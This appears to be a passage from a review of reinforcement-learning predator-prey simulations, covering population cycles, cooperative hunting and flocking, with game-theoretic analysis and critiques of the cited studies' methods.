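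Mandl and colleagues compared skilled and unskilled animals more directly. Up to 400 sheep and 400 wolves moved around a square arena, each controlled by a small neural network. Some networks had random weights, while others came from an evolutionary search that favoured animals that gained energy. With randomly chosen rules for energy, births and deaths, neither the skilled nor the unskilled animals produced lasting, linked population cycles.

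The team then kept the networks fixed and searched for better values of 12 constants in the rules, such as the energy that sheep gain from grass and how long a wolf can survive without eating. The search scored each simulation on whether both species persisted, whether their numbers swung widely enough, and whether the wolves followed the sheep with a delay of 600 steps. Each search ran 2,400 simulations, trying 16 sets of constants in each of 150 rounds. Afterwards, the populations of both kinds of animal cycled.

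The random animals had smoother and more regular cycles, while the evolved ones had noisier cycles but better scores. Skill was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for cycles, and whether they appeared depended on the constants in the rules. The comparison between the two kinds of animal is less certain, because random sheep survived only when grass was spread over the whole arena. The random animals' populations also came close to the ceiling of 400, which may have shaped their cycles by stopping births.

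### Three worlds in which both species learn

Yang's team trained only the predators. Yamada and colleagues trained both species on a 600-by-600 grid whose opposite edges join, starting with 1,000 of each. A predator loses health at every move and automatically kills the nearest prey in the 5-by-5 square around it, while prey never go hungry. Each animal sees only its surroundings, so the team gave the networks a memory.

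A network with memory learns from unbroken sequences of steps, and a death would cut a sequence short. So the team ran each stretch of training in a temporary copy of the world, where animals that died received the penalty but were not removed. It then discarded the copy and let the animals act in the original world.

The study used three versions of this world.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
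|---|---|---|---|
| Births | In proportion to the population | Two nearby animals mate | As in 1, but each newborn inherits traits from two parents |
| Predator's reward | 1 for a catch | 1 for a catch, 4 for a birth | 1 for a catch, shared if several predators make it |
| Prey's reward | −1 when caught | −1 when caught, 4 for a birth | −1 when caught |
| Result with random animals | Irregular cycles | No cycles | Slow evolution of attack and resilience |
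| Result with trained animals | Regular cycles or a steady balance | Shrinking cycles | Faster evolution of attack and resilience |

In Environment 1, the number of newborns of each species at each step is its population N multiplied by a rate p, which is 0.003 for predators and 0.006 for prey. Yamada and colleagues describe a minimum of one newborn per species per step, which requires max(1, N × p), but their printed formula is min(1, N × p), which allows at most one. With 1,000 prey, the printed formula gives one newborn per step and the corrected one gives six.

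The minimum of one newborn per step prevents permanent extinction and gives rare species a large advantage. Thirty predators would normally produce one newborn every 11 steps, but this rule gives them one every step. The rule increases births whenever there are fewer than about 333 predators or 167 prey.

Populations still cycled in this world when the animals moved at random. The cycles require little skill. If 800 prey were scattered at random, the square around a predator would contain one about once in 18 steps. But the peaks came at uneven intervals and varied in height, and the number of prey often stayed near zero for a long time before recovering. Without the guaranteed newborns, some of these low points could have ended in extinction.

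Populations of trained animals cycled much more regularly than those of random animals. They peaked at about 1,200 predators and 800 prey, far below the random animals' peaks, and successive cycles nearly overlapped when plotted against each other. These were test runs after training, which suggests that the animals did not need to keep learning to sustain the cycles. However, with a different set of networks trained in the same world, the populations cycled for about 10,000 steps and then settled at nearly constant numbers.

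In Environment 2, animals must be close together to mate, within an area of 15 by 15 cells. When the animals acted randomly, prey multiplied because crowded animals easily find mates, but predators became so rare that they seldom met, and no cycles appeared. The populations did cycle when the animals were trained, so learned behaviour was necessary for cycles in this environment.

To check that training had worked, the team also released three types of each species into this world, with 1,000 animals of each type. One type moved at random, one had trained but no longer learned, and one kept learning. The random animals soon disappeared. Among the prey, those that kept learning eventually replaced those that had stopped, while the two trained types of predator remained about equally common. Learning helped animals compete with their own species, but this doesn't show that it caused the cycles.

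Yamada and colleagues concluded that the populations in Environment 2 follow quasi-cycles because the autocorrelation oscillated only weakly, while in Environment 1 it resembled that of a regular cycle. They also cited the shrinking loops in a plot of predators against prey as confirmation. But shrinking loops show only that the populations are approaching a balance, and a quasi-cycle continues after that because chance keeps it going. The autocorrelation also weakens in a run that is still approaching a balance, so it doesn't distinguish the two. A longer run, analysed after the loops had stopped shrinking, would have tested the claim.

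The restocking rule could also explain the shrinking. In this environment the team added one predator and one prey at every step. If we add one of each per step to the Lotka-Volterra equations, they become

dN/dt = bN − kNP + 1

dP/dt = cNP − mP + 1

At the equilibrium N\* and P\*, each rate is zero, so b − kP\* = −1/N\* and cN\* − m = −1/P\*. Small deviations x in prey and y in predators then follow

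dx/dt = −x/N\* − kN\*y

dy/dt = cP\*x − y/P\*

The terms −x/N\* and −y/P\* damp the population swings, which shrink at a rate of ½(1/N\* + 1/P\*) per step. With 1,000 of each species, the swings fall to about 37% of their previous size every 1,000 steps. Mating counteracts this because animals breed faster when they are crowded, so the actual damping could be weaker. Still, a rule that the team added only to prevent extinction can turn steady cycles into fading ones.

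In Environment 3, each predator has a speed and an attack strength, and each prey has a speed and a resilience. An attack reduces the prey's resilience by the predator's attack strength, and the prey dies when its resilience reaches zero. For each newborn, the program picks two living parents at random and draws a number r between 0 and 1. The newborn's trait is r times one parent's value plus (1 − r) times the other's, with an occasional random mutation. Animals that live longer have more chances to be parents, so useful traits spread without any explicit ranking.

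After 200,000 steps, the average attack strength of trained predators was about 5 and the average resilience of trained prey was about 5.5. Among animals that moved at random, both were about 3.5. Yamada and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enhances evolution, probably because trained predators and prey interact more often. Both traits also rose among the random animals, so predation drives this arms race even without learning, and learning speeds it up. In nature, drawbacks of these traits, such as a need for more food, would slow the race, but the team describes none.

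### Whose learning steadies the populations?

Training both species at once doesn't show which one's learning affects the cycles. Wang, Cheng and Wang (2019), in *Deep-Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Evolution in a Predator–Prey System*, trained each species separately. They placed 500 predators and 2,000 prey on a 100 by 100 grid and ran each case for 20,000 steps. A predator starves after about ten steps without food, and one that eats a prey produces one offspring with probability 0.8.

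| Who learns | Average predators | Average prey |
|---|---|---|
| Neither species | 881 | 1,655 |
| Predators only | 934 | 1,849 |
| Prey only | 813 | 1,760 |
| Both | 730 | 1,732 |
| Both, but prey start 500 steps late | 825 | 1,944 |
| Both, but predators start 500 steps late | 565, died out | 3,617 |
| Both, but prey train half as often | 532, died out | 3,790 |
| Both, but predators train half as often | 819 | 1,922 |

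Wang and colleagues conclude that learning by predators stabilises the ecosystem, while learning by prey puts predators at risk. They attribute the two extinctions to a mismatch in learning, arguing that predators that start late cannot keep up with the prey, and that predators that train more often settle on a strategy the prey then learn to defeat. But giving predators a head start did no harm, whereas training them more often coincided with extinction. Each result comes from a single run, so chance could explain this pattern. They also note that larger grids are more stable, as we would expect if chance matters.

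In a second test, the animals acted at random for 1,500 steps and then switched to the trained networks. When only the predators switched, both populations grew and became steadier. When only the prey switched, the populations oscillated strongly, and predators repeatedly fell to low numbers. However, in the original training runs, prey numbers oscillated less when only the prey learned than when only the predators did.

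The rewards may explain part of the steadying effect. A predator's reward, as printed, is 20 for each prey in a neighbouring cell, 10 for each one two cells away, and −10 if it sees none. A predator that eats the only prey in view therefore goes from 20 to −10. The reward is meant to encourage hunting, but it also encourages predators to keep prey alive nearby, which could stabilise the populations even if the predators have no skill at hunting.

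In *A reinforcement learning-based predator-prey model*, Wang, Zheng and Wang (2020) again found that learning by predators steadied the ecosystem, while learning by prey made it oscillate and endangered the predators. When both species learned, the predator population was larger and steadier than when only one did. In the 2019 runs, by contrast, there were fewer predators when both species learned than when either learned alone. The 2020 model also made prey balance eating against breeding, so the effect of both species learning seems to depend on the details of the model.

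In *Co-Evolution of Predator-Prey Ecosystems by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained both species together on a 50 by 50 grid, starting with 100 predators and 500 prey. Predators starve after 15 steps without food and produce one offspring with probability 0.2 when they catch a prey. Prey live at most 30 steps and produce one offspring with probability 0.6 when they move to an empty cell. Unchecked, 500 prey would fill all 2,500 cells within four steps, so lack of space limits the prey, as it does in McKane and Newman's model.

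Both populations swung widely around low numbers when the animals followed random policies. With trained policies, they fluctuated less and around higher numbers, with prey outnumbering predators, in runs with three different random seeds. The populations changed in the same way when the animals acted at random for 500 steps and then switched to the trained policies. The result also held when the researchers changed the starting populations by 20% or used grids of 40 by 40 or 60 by 60 cells.

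Training therefore made the cycles smaller. The remaining fluctuations look like the quasi-cycles of a crowded population, but Park and colleagues did not run the autocorrelation test. Part of the improvement may come from prey simply learning not to move into a predator's cell. Prey that try this get eaten, and prey that act randomly try it regularly.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* reports that learning by predators tends to stabilize ecosystems and learning by prey often destabilizes them. This pattern rests on four studies, including the three above. Two of the four come from largely the same team, and Park and colleagues did not train the species separately, so the evidence for a general rule is thin.

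Simple theory also predicts something different. Dobramysl and colleagues analyse the Lotka-Volterra equations with a limit on the number of prey. Let u be the predators' hunting rate divided by the lowest rate at which they can survive. Below u = 1 the predators die out. Between 1 and

½(1 + √(1 + σ/μ))

the populations return to equilibrium smoothly, where σ is the prey's birth rate and μ the predators' death rate. Above that value they return with oscillations. If σ and μ are equal, the boundary is about 1.21. Predators that learn to catch more prey should therefore make the system oscillate more, and prey that learn to escape should make it smoother until the predators starve. The theory agrees with the experiments that prey learning endangers predators, but not that it causes oscillations. Predators in the simulations must therefore be learning something other than a higher kill rate,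 or the way animals spread across the grid changes the outcome.

### How closely do the cycles resemble those in nature?

The best-known natural example is the Canadian lynx and its prey, the snowshoe hare. The Hudson's Bay Company's fur-trading records go back to the early nineteenth century and show sharp peaks in both species every few years. These are counts of furs rather than animals, but Dobramysl and colleagues describe them as a classic example of Lotka-Volterra oscillations.

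Most studies of learning agents compare their results with the Lotka-Volterra model rather than with records of real populations. Yamada and colleagues looked for loops that overlap, and Park and colleagues noted a similar pattern but state that they used no real-world data. A resemblance in shape is weak evidence, because animals that act at random can produce loops too. McKane and Newman suggest that chance births and deaths may be enough to explain the cycles in real populations. If so, a simulation could closely resemble nature without modelling the animals' behaviour correctly.

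Fitting equations to the simulated populations gives a stricter test. For the bachelor's thesis *Ecosystem Simulation for Environmental Policies using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lopez Ruiz trained predators and prey by Q-learning and ran them for 2,000 steps with each of 50 random seeds. The policies with the best overall coexistence relied on a quirk of the grid's edges, not on an ecological balance. When Lopez Ruiz fitted standard equations to these runs, the equilibrium number of predators was about 120 times what the same equations had predicted for a well-mixed population. The visible oscillations were random noise from births and deaths. Policies that hunted more realistically failed to keep both species alive.

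Animals in these simulations also eat differently from animals in nature. Yamada and colleagues list unlimited appetite among the extreme simplifications of the Lotka-Volterra model, but their own prey need no food, and the predators of Yang's team could eat without limit. According to McKane and Newman, conventional models with a limit on prey numbers need a further mechanism, such as predators that become full, to produce stable cycles. Simulations in which predators never become full therefore omit one of the standard explanations for the cycles they aim to reproduce.

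Some recent simulations are more realistic. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem*, a master's thesis by Palak (2026), simulates a world in which sheep have to balance grazing with trips to water while wolves hunt them. Wolves, sheep and grass rose and fell together over a 10,000-step run. After long training, three learning algorithms each kept the ecosystem going about as well as a set of hand-written rules. However, the main tests stopped after 4,000 steps, so they could not distinguish between methods that all lasted that long. The animals did about as well on maps that Palak derived from satellite images of Stelvio National Park in the Italian Alps as on artificial ones.

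*Agent-based ecosystem modeling with deep reinforcement learning* (Strannegård, Palka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison with field data. It simulated wolves, chamois (a goat-like Alpine animal) and vegetation, and checked the results by pattern-oriented modelling, which tests a model against several observed patterns at once, making it harder to succeed by matching a single curve. The simulated species coexisted for a long time in several landscapes, and their behaviour was qualitatively consistent with real animals' behaviour. The model also did better than a hand-written one. An earlier version, *Predicting Ecosystem Resilience Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), covered ten Alpine ecosystems and compared the model's output with empirical data.

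Even this checks a finished model rather than fitting a learning model to a long record of wild populations. Such a fit would also have to match the record better than simpler models do, including one whose animals act at random and have well-chosen birth and death rates. The 2026 review raises a similar concern about behavioural experiments, where other models of adaptive behaviour may match the data as well as reinforcement learning does.

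## When do predators hunt together and prey gather in groups?

Learning agents hunt together or gather in groups mainly when doing so benefits each of them. The experiments offer much evidence of this kind of coordination, in which each animal does best by cooperating as long as the others do. They offer little evidence of costly cooperation, in which an animal would gain by leaving the work to others. Most experiments also keep the number of animals fixed, so they show how groups form but not how grouping affects the populations.

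### The arithmetic of sharing

Suppose a deer provides 10 units of meat, which the wolves that hunt it split equally. If a group of n wolves catches the deer with probability Hₙ, each member can expect 10Hₙ/n units. Hunting in the group therefore beats hunting alone when

Hₙ > nH₁.

Two wolves must more than double a lone wolf's chance, and three must more than triple it. Wolves that chase the same deer without helping each other can't do this. If each has an independent chance H₁, at least one of them succeeds with probability

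Hₙ = 1 − (1 − H₁)ⁿ.

For two or more wolves this is always less than nH₁, because sometimes more than one wolf would have succeeded and there is only one deer. The table compares wolves that hunt independently with wolves that help each other, for example by cutting off the deer's escape. The cooperating wolves' chances are illustrative.

| Wolves | Chance of a catch, independent | Meat per wolf | Chance of a catch, helping each other | Meat per wolf |
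|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.6 | 0.84 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 0.95 | 1.9 |

Helpful wolves do best in a pair, but a pair may not last because lone wolves gain by joining it. A lone wolf expects to eat 2 units, compared with 2.8 if it joins a pair and 2.3 if it joins a trio. If the members can't keep newcomers out, as in the world of Yang and colleagues, the pack grows to four and each wolf eats less than it would in a pair.

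Now suppose each of two wolves can hunt hares instead, and a hare is a certain catch worth 2.5 units. If both wolves hunt the deer, each gets 3 units on average. A wolf that hunts the deer alone gets 2 on average. The deer is therefore the better choice only if the other wolf hunts it too. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. If q is the probability that the other wolf hunts the deer, a wolf should do the same when 3q + 2(1 − q) > 2.5, or q > 0.5.

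This is a stag hunt only if a hare is worth between 2 and 3 units. Below 2, a wolf should always hunt the deer, and above 3 it should always hunt hares. For independent wolves, no hare value creates a stag hunt, because each wolf gets less from hunting a deer in a pair (1.8) than from hunting one alone (2). The sheep and rabbits in Yang and colleagues' work could create a stag hunt, since a lone predator got nothing from a sheep.

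Chasing also takes energy, which makes free riding possible. Suppose there are no hares, and each wolf either chases the deer or hangs back and eats its half of whatever the other catches. A second chaser raises the chance of a catch from 0.2 to 0.6. That adds 4 units of meat on average, but the second chaser gets only 2 of them. If a chase takes less than 2 units of energy, a wolf with a chasing partner should chase too. If it takes 2.5, the wolf should hang back, because it expects 1 unit by hanging back and a net 0.5 by chasing. If both hang back, they catch nothing.

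### Greed and fear

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) uses four payoffs to define when a game of this kind is a social dilemma. The table gives these payoffs for the two examples above. Cooperating means going for the deer in one example and chasing in the other.

| Payoff | Deer or hare | Chase or hang back (cost 2.5) |
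|---|---|---|
| R, when both cooperate | 3 | 0.5 |
| T, for defecting against a cooperator | 2.5 | 1 |
| S, for cooperating with a defector | 2 | −1.5 |
| P, when both defect | 2.5 | 0 |

A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and the players have at least one of two motives to defect. Greed means T > R, so a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. Fear means P > S, so a player is better off defecting if its partner defects. Choosing between deer and hare involves only fear, as every stag hunt does. The costly chase involves both motives, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. A game with greed but no fear is called Chicken.

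A wolf may spend many steps finding a partner, following it and closing in on the prey. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the inequalities to policies rather than single moves. They choose one set of policies that count as cooperating and another that count as defecting, and define R, T, S and P as the long-run payoffs when players follow these policies from a given starting state. A stochastic game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs satisfy the inequalities from at least one starting state.

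A game can meet the definition through fear alone, without any temptation to be selfish. The restraint game therefore meets it even at a discount factor of 0.9, where no predator gains by being greedy when its partner is restrained.

### Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tested the idea in a game called Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase one prey around a grid. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, is rewarded. A lone wolf within the radius gets r_lone, and if both wolves are within it, each gets r_team. They justify the difference by supposing that two wolves can better defend a carcass from scavengers, though the game has no scavengers.

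Each wolf learned with its own deep Q-network, which had two hidden layers of 32 units. Each wolf saw 15 cells ahead and 10 to each side, and treated the other wolf as part of the environment. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the default discount factor was 0.99.

The wolves hunted together more often when the team reward was larger relative to the lone reward. In some runs, they learned to find each other first and then go after the prey together. In others, a wolf learned to find the prey and wait beside it until its partner arrived.

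A larger capture radius also increased the average number of wolves per capture. This result is harder to interpret than the effect of the team reward, because the count includes any wolf within the radius. Widening the radius would raise the count even if the wolves moved exactly as before.

To turn the learned behaviour into a payoff matrix, the researchers took these steps:

1. They trained wolves with a large team reward and capture radius, and labelled their policies cooperative.
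2. They trained others with a small reward and radius, and labelled their policies defecting.
3. They drew policies from the two sets, paired them in every combination, and let each pair play an episode.
4. They repeated this until the average payoffs settled, which gave R, T, S and P for each setting of the game.

Different settings produced stag hunts, games of Chicken and prisoner's dilemmas, and some produced no dilemma. The labels depend on the setting in which a policy was trained, so a "cooperative" wolf is one that learned where hunting together earned high rewards.

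Lost hunting time could explain the greed here, even though the wolves never divide anything and each gets more when both are present. A wolf that looks or waits for its partner has less time to hunt, while a wolf that simply chases the prey still collects r_team if its partner happens to be close, and so free rides on the first wolf's effort to cooperate.

Wolves with larger networks also hunted alone less often, which the researchers attribute to how hard it is to take a partner into account. In their other game, Gathering, two players collected apples and could temporarily remove each other with a beam. Agents with larger networks defected more in this game, because aiming at a rival is harder than picking apples. What agents learn therefore depends on how hard each policy is to learn as well as on its reward.

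In Wolfpack, higher discount factors led to more lone hunting, which is surprising because patient wolves should hunt together more. In a single hunt where a team capture gives twice the reward of a lone one, a wolf with a discount factor of 0.99 should wait up to 68 steps for its partner, and a wolf with 0.9 only six. Leibo and colleagues explain why patience encourages attacks in Gathering, where removing a rival brings rewards later, but they don't explain the Wolfpack result.

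Later researchers have built the choice between stag and hare into a benchmark. In the version used in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026), a single predator can catch a hare. A stag brings a high reward, but at least two adjacent predators must act simultaneously to catch it, and the team receives a penalty if the attempt fails. Successful hunters leave the grid for the rest of the episode.

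Learners facing the same payoffs can reach different equilibria depending on how averse they are to the risk of an unreliable partner. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) used a simpler game in which two agents walked around a nine-by-nine grid and picked up either a stag or a hare. If their choices differed, the agent with the stag got 0 and the one with the hare got 2. Learners with little aversion to risk settled on stags, as did two comparison algorithms, while highly risk-averse learners settled on hares.

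### Chasers and blockers

Wolfpack measured whether wolves were near each other but not how they divided the work. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) looked for separate roles like those of lions and chimpanzees, where some animals drive the prey and others block its escape. Biologists have often thought that dividing roles this way requires a large brain.

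One, two or three predators chased a single prey in a square arena for up to 30 seconds. A predator earned 1 for catching the prey, the prey lost 1 when caught, and any animal that left the arena lost 1. The predators' maximum acceleration was 20% higher than the prey's, equal to it, or 20% lower. In the individual condition only the predator that made the catch was rewarded, and in the shared condition all of them were. Each animal trained its own network for a million episodes and knew the positions and velocities of the others.

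When predators were as fast as the prey or faster, a single predator succeeded in about 99% of hunts, so additional predators helped little. Slow predators rarely succeeded alone, and their success rose with each additional predator. The rise was much larger than the formula for independent hunters predicts, except in pairs with individual rewards.

A group can beat the formula for independent predators and still not succeed often enough to make sharing a carcass worthwhile. If a lone predator succeeds 10% of the time, three independent predators would succeed 27% of the time, but three that share equally must succeed 30% of the time for each to eat as much as it would alone. The two figures are close when lone hunts usually fail, so groups that beat the formula by a wide margin would probably have gained even if they had to divide the carcass.

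To identify the predators' roles, the researchers mapped where each animal spent its time and compared the predators' maps with the prey's. A chaser follows the prey, so its map should correlate strongly with the prey's, while a blocker's should not.

| Group | Reward | Correlation of each predator's map with the prey's |
|---|---|---|
| Two predators | Individual | 0.83, 0.78 |
| Two predators | Shared | 0.65, 0.01 |
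| Three predators | Individual | 0.41, 0.56, 0.45 |
| Three predators | Shared | 0.17, 0.54, 0.03 |

When two predators shared rewards, one chased the prey while the other stayed in a small part of the arena and cut it off, whereas both chased when they were rewarded individually. In one pair of example runs from the same starting positions, the predators with shared rewards caught the prey in three seconds, while those with individual rewards failed to catch it in 30.

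"Shared" is a slightly misleading name, because each predator received the full reward of 1 for any catch, so three predators earned 3 in total from one prey. Moving carried no penalty, so no predator could gain by letting the others work. The blocker served its own interest, so the experiment shows coordination. The predators also couldn't choose to hunt alone, because the researchers set the group size.

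Three predators did not need shared rewards and succeeded about as often with individual ones. When a reviewer asked why, Tsutsui and colleagues pointed to the limited space, in which predators hunting for themselves sometimes blocked the prey by using the edge of the arena and the movements of other predators. The edge may matter a great deal, since a hunt also counted as successful if the prey left the arena, whereas prey in open country could keep running.

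Making predators divide each catch is a harder test. Ritz and colleagues did this in the world where predators learned to leave some prey alive. Kölle and colleagues report that group hunting emerged there too, even though the predators could starve and could lose prey to rivals.

### How simple are the hunting rules?

The predators in the study of chasers and blockers learned to divide the work without looking far ahead. The discount factor was 0.9 and each step lasted a tenth of a second, so the effective horizon was one second. A catch three seconds away was worth about 4% of an immediate one.

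The internal activity of the networks varied with the distances between predators and prey, especially with shared rewards. The researchers therefore programmed simple predators whose choices depended mainly on distance. Each predator checked which of the two was closer to the prey, and the farther one also checked whether its partner was within a fifth of the arena's width of the prey. One predator then chased, took a shortcut or approached, while the other chased or waited in ambush near the top or bottom of the arena. These predators behaved much like the trained ones.

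This shows that simple rules are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the networks used those rules. The reviewers noted that a network can represent its partner's likely behaviour in its weights even if nobody designed it to. Tsutsui and colleagues then narrowed their claim to say only that the agents had no explicit equivalent of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think.

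They also trained small networks to imitate the programmed predators. These networks predicted the predators' actions correctly at most 60–70% of the time, yet their internal activity looked somewhat like that of the original networks. Similar internal activity is therefore weak evidence that two networks decide in the same way.

The trained predators also did well against unfamiliar opponents, in this case prey that ten people controlled with a joystick. More predators again meant more catches and shorter hunts. The people escaped less often than the trained prey. A lone predator sometimes behaved oddly against them, for example by staying in one place, but groups rarely did.

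Some fish may hunt by simple rules too. *Modeling Predator-Prey Dynamics with Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) describes predators that take turns attacking, which makes each of them more efficient without requiring them to take up particular positions. The paper also mentions yellow saddle goatfish, which take different roles when hunting around coral.

### Why prey might gather

Grouping can protect prey even if none of them helps the others. Suppose each attack on a group kills one member at random. In a group of n, an animal's risk per attack is 1/n, so grouping makes it safer if the group attracts fewer than n times as many attacks as a lone animal would. A crowd can also confuse a predator, and an animal in the middle has neighbours between itself and danger. Those neighbours gain nothing from shielding it, so a herd can form out of pure self-interest. Prey can also defend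 themselves by avoiding predators, and in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, prey that did so lived alongside prey that gathered in groups.

Many simulations build an advantage of grouping into the rules. *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (2012) made attacks less effective when a predator could see more prey. Prey evolved to swarm even though they couldn't sense predators. Swarming no longer helped them when the predator could see only the 60 degrees in front of it or less. The experiment shows that confusion can cause swarming, but it assumes that seeing more prey confuses predators.

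Other studies reward agents directly for staying in a group. In *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (2025), agents lost reward for being too far from others or too close to them, and learned to move together in one direction. Without the penalty for crowding, they formed a disordered swarm. Only the shared direction emerged from learning, since the reward already favored staying together.

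### Flocks under survival pressure

*Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2023) removed such terms. A predator received a reward of 1 while touching a prey, and the prey received −1. Both species also received a small penalty for moving, equal to 0.01 times the forward effort plus 0.1 times the rate of turning. Three predators and ten prey trained for 2,000 episodes of 100 steps in a square world whose opposite edges joined. All animals of a species shared one policy network. Caught prey stayed in the simulation, and no animals died or bred.

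The researchers measured sparsity and alignment. Sparsity is the average distance from a prey to the nearest other prey, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance. Alignment is the average of cos(φ/2), where φ is the angle between the headings of nearest neighbours. It is 1 when neighbours face the same way and about 0.64 when they face in random directions.

During training, sparsity fell from 22% to 19% and alignment rose from 0.65 to 0.82. Ten prey scattered at random in this world would have a sparsity of about 23%, so the prey started out almost randomly spaced and ended only slightly closer together. Alignment changed more, although 0.82 still corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees between neighbours. These averages include the start of each episode, before flocks had formed. In an established flock, sparsity fell to about 15% and alignment reached 0.96. When the prey trained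 without predators, neither measure changed.

The reward contained no term for grouping, and the control shows that predators caused the change. But three other design choices make alignment easier:

- All prey shared one network. Two neighbours on the same side of a predator see almost the same scene, so the network gives them almost the same instructions.
- At full effort, turning cost five times as much as moving forward, which discouraged prey from changing direction once they were moving together.
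- The joined edges let a flock flee in a straight line forever.

Separate flocks headed in different directions, which suggests that the prey hadn't all learned one fixed direction, though they could have because each knew its own heading. Alignment also dropped to 0.75 when the animals could see only a third of the greatest distance possible in their world, so seeing others mattered. Training a separate network for each prey would show how much of the flocking depends on the shared network.

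To check whether the prey were merely running from the same predators, Li and colleagues also removed the predators after training, and the prey still moved in alignment. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that prey aligned and moved closer together when predators were present, but stayed aligned without moving any closer when predators were absent. Prey therefore appear to draw together in response to a predator, while alignment can persist without one.

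This evidence does not show that flocking protected the prey, because the researchers did not compare how often predators caught prey inside and outside flocks. They describe scenes in which a predator gave up when its target joined a flock, and others in which predators scattered a flock and then picked off isolated animals. They suggest that flocks are largely a by-product of predators squeezing the prey into the remaining space. If so, the prey were neither cooperating nor deliberately coordinating. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* cites the study as showing that survival pressure can lead to swarming. The evidence supports that claim, but not the stronger claim that swarming helped the prey survive.

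In the same study, the prey took up a different formation in a walled arena. When they received a penalty of 0.1 for touching a wall, they swam in a circle, as some fish and insects do. Only the prey were learning in this test, because the predators were programmed to always head for the nearest prey.

### Fish that all swim the same way

The survival rewards in *Aquarium* also included nothing for staying close together, but the rules could still favor grouping. Kölle and colleagues modeled confusion by having the shark pick a random target at every step when it could see several fish. A fish near others could therefore benefit because the shark might switch to a different target.

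The researchers expected swarms but did not clearly find them. Fish that shared a network moved in a common direction, which is one part of flocking, but the researchers did not measure how closely the fish kept together. They describe the behaviour as a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes can't improve even though a better one exists.

Fish with separate networks tended only slightly to move away from the shark. This suggests that shared networks account for some of the order in simulated flocks. Fish that all follow one policy can easily move in the same direction, but separate learners must each discover a common direction while the others are still changing theirs.

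Swarming can be a Nash equilibrium even though prey would do better if they didn't swarm, as Hahn and colleagues showed in a 2020 study mentioned by Kölle and colleagues. For example, suppose a prey animal has a 30% risk of capture if all the prey scatter, 50% if they all swarm, and 80% if it alone leaves the swarm. No animal gains by leaving by itself, so the swarm persists, even though all of them would be safer if they scattered.

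Agents can also learn to gather when there are no predators to avoid. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026), agents that could perceive only each other learned to search for targets. Each learned independently and was rewarded only for its own efficiency, yet they formed groups. If prey cluster in an ecosystem with both food and predators, a researcher would therefore need to remove each in turn to find the cause.

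How predators attack also matters. *Boids of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) evolves the rules prey use to respond to their neighbours under several predator attack strategies.

### Does any animal pay for the group?

An experiment can clearly show that an animal sacrifices something to cooperate only if the animal could do better by dropping out. Most of these experiments leave out the penalties that would create this temptation. Tsutsui and colleagues did not penalize their predators for chasing. The flocking prey were penalized for moving, but a prey that stayed still could not have benefited from its neighbours' efforts. Wolfpack comes closest, since its payoff matrices sometimes included greed, meaning that an agent gained more by defecting against a cooperating partner than by cooperating with it.

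A direct test would make chasing use energy and let animals that hang back eat from the same carcass. Researchers could then increase the energy used until it exceeded a hunter's own share of the extra meat, which was 2 units in the example of the two wolves. If the wolves only coordinate, the second one should stop chasing at that point. If it continued, the researchers would have to look for a reason outside the immediate payoff, such as a partner that stops helping free riders or a reward that counts relatives, like that of the old agents that let their kin eat them.
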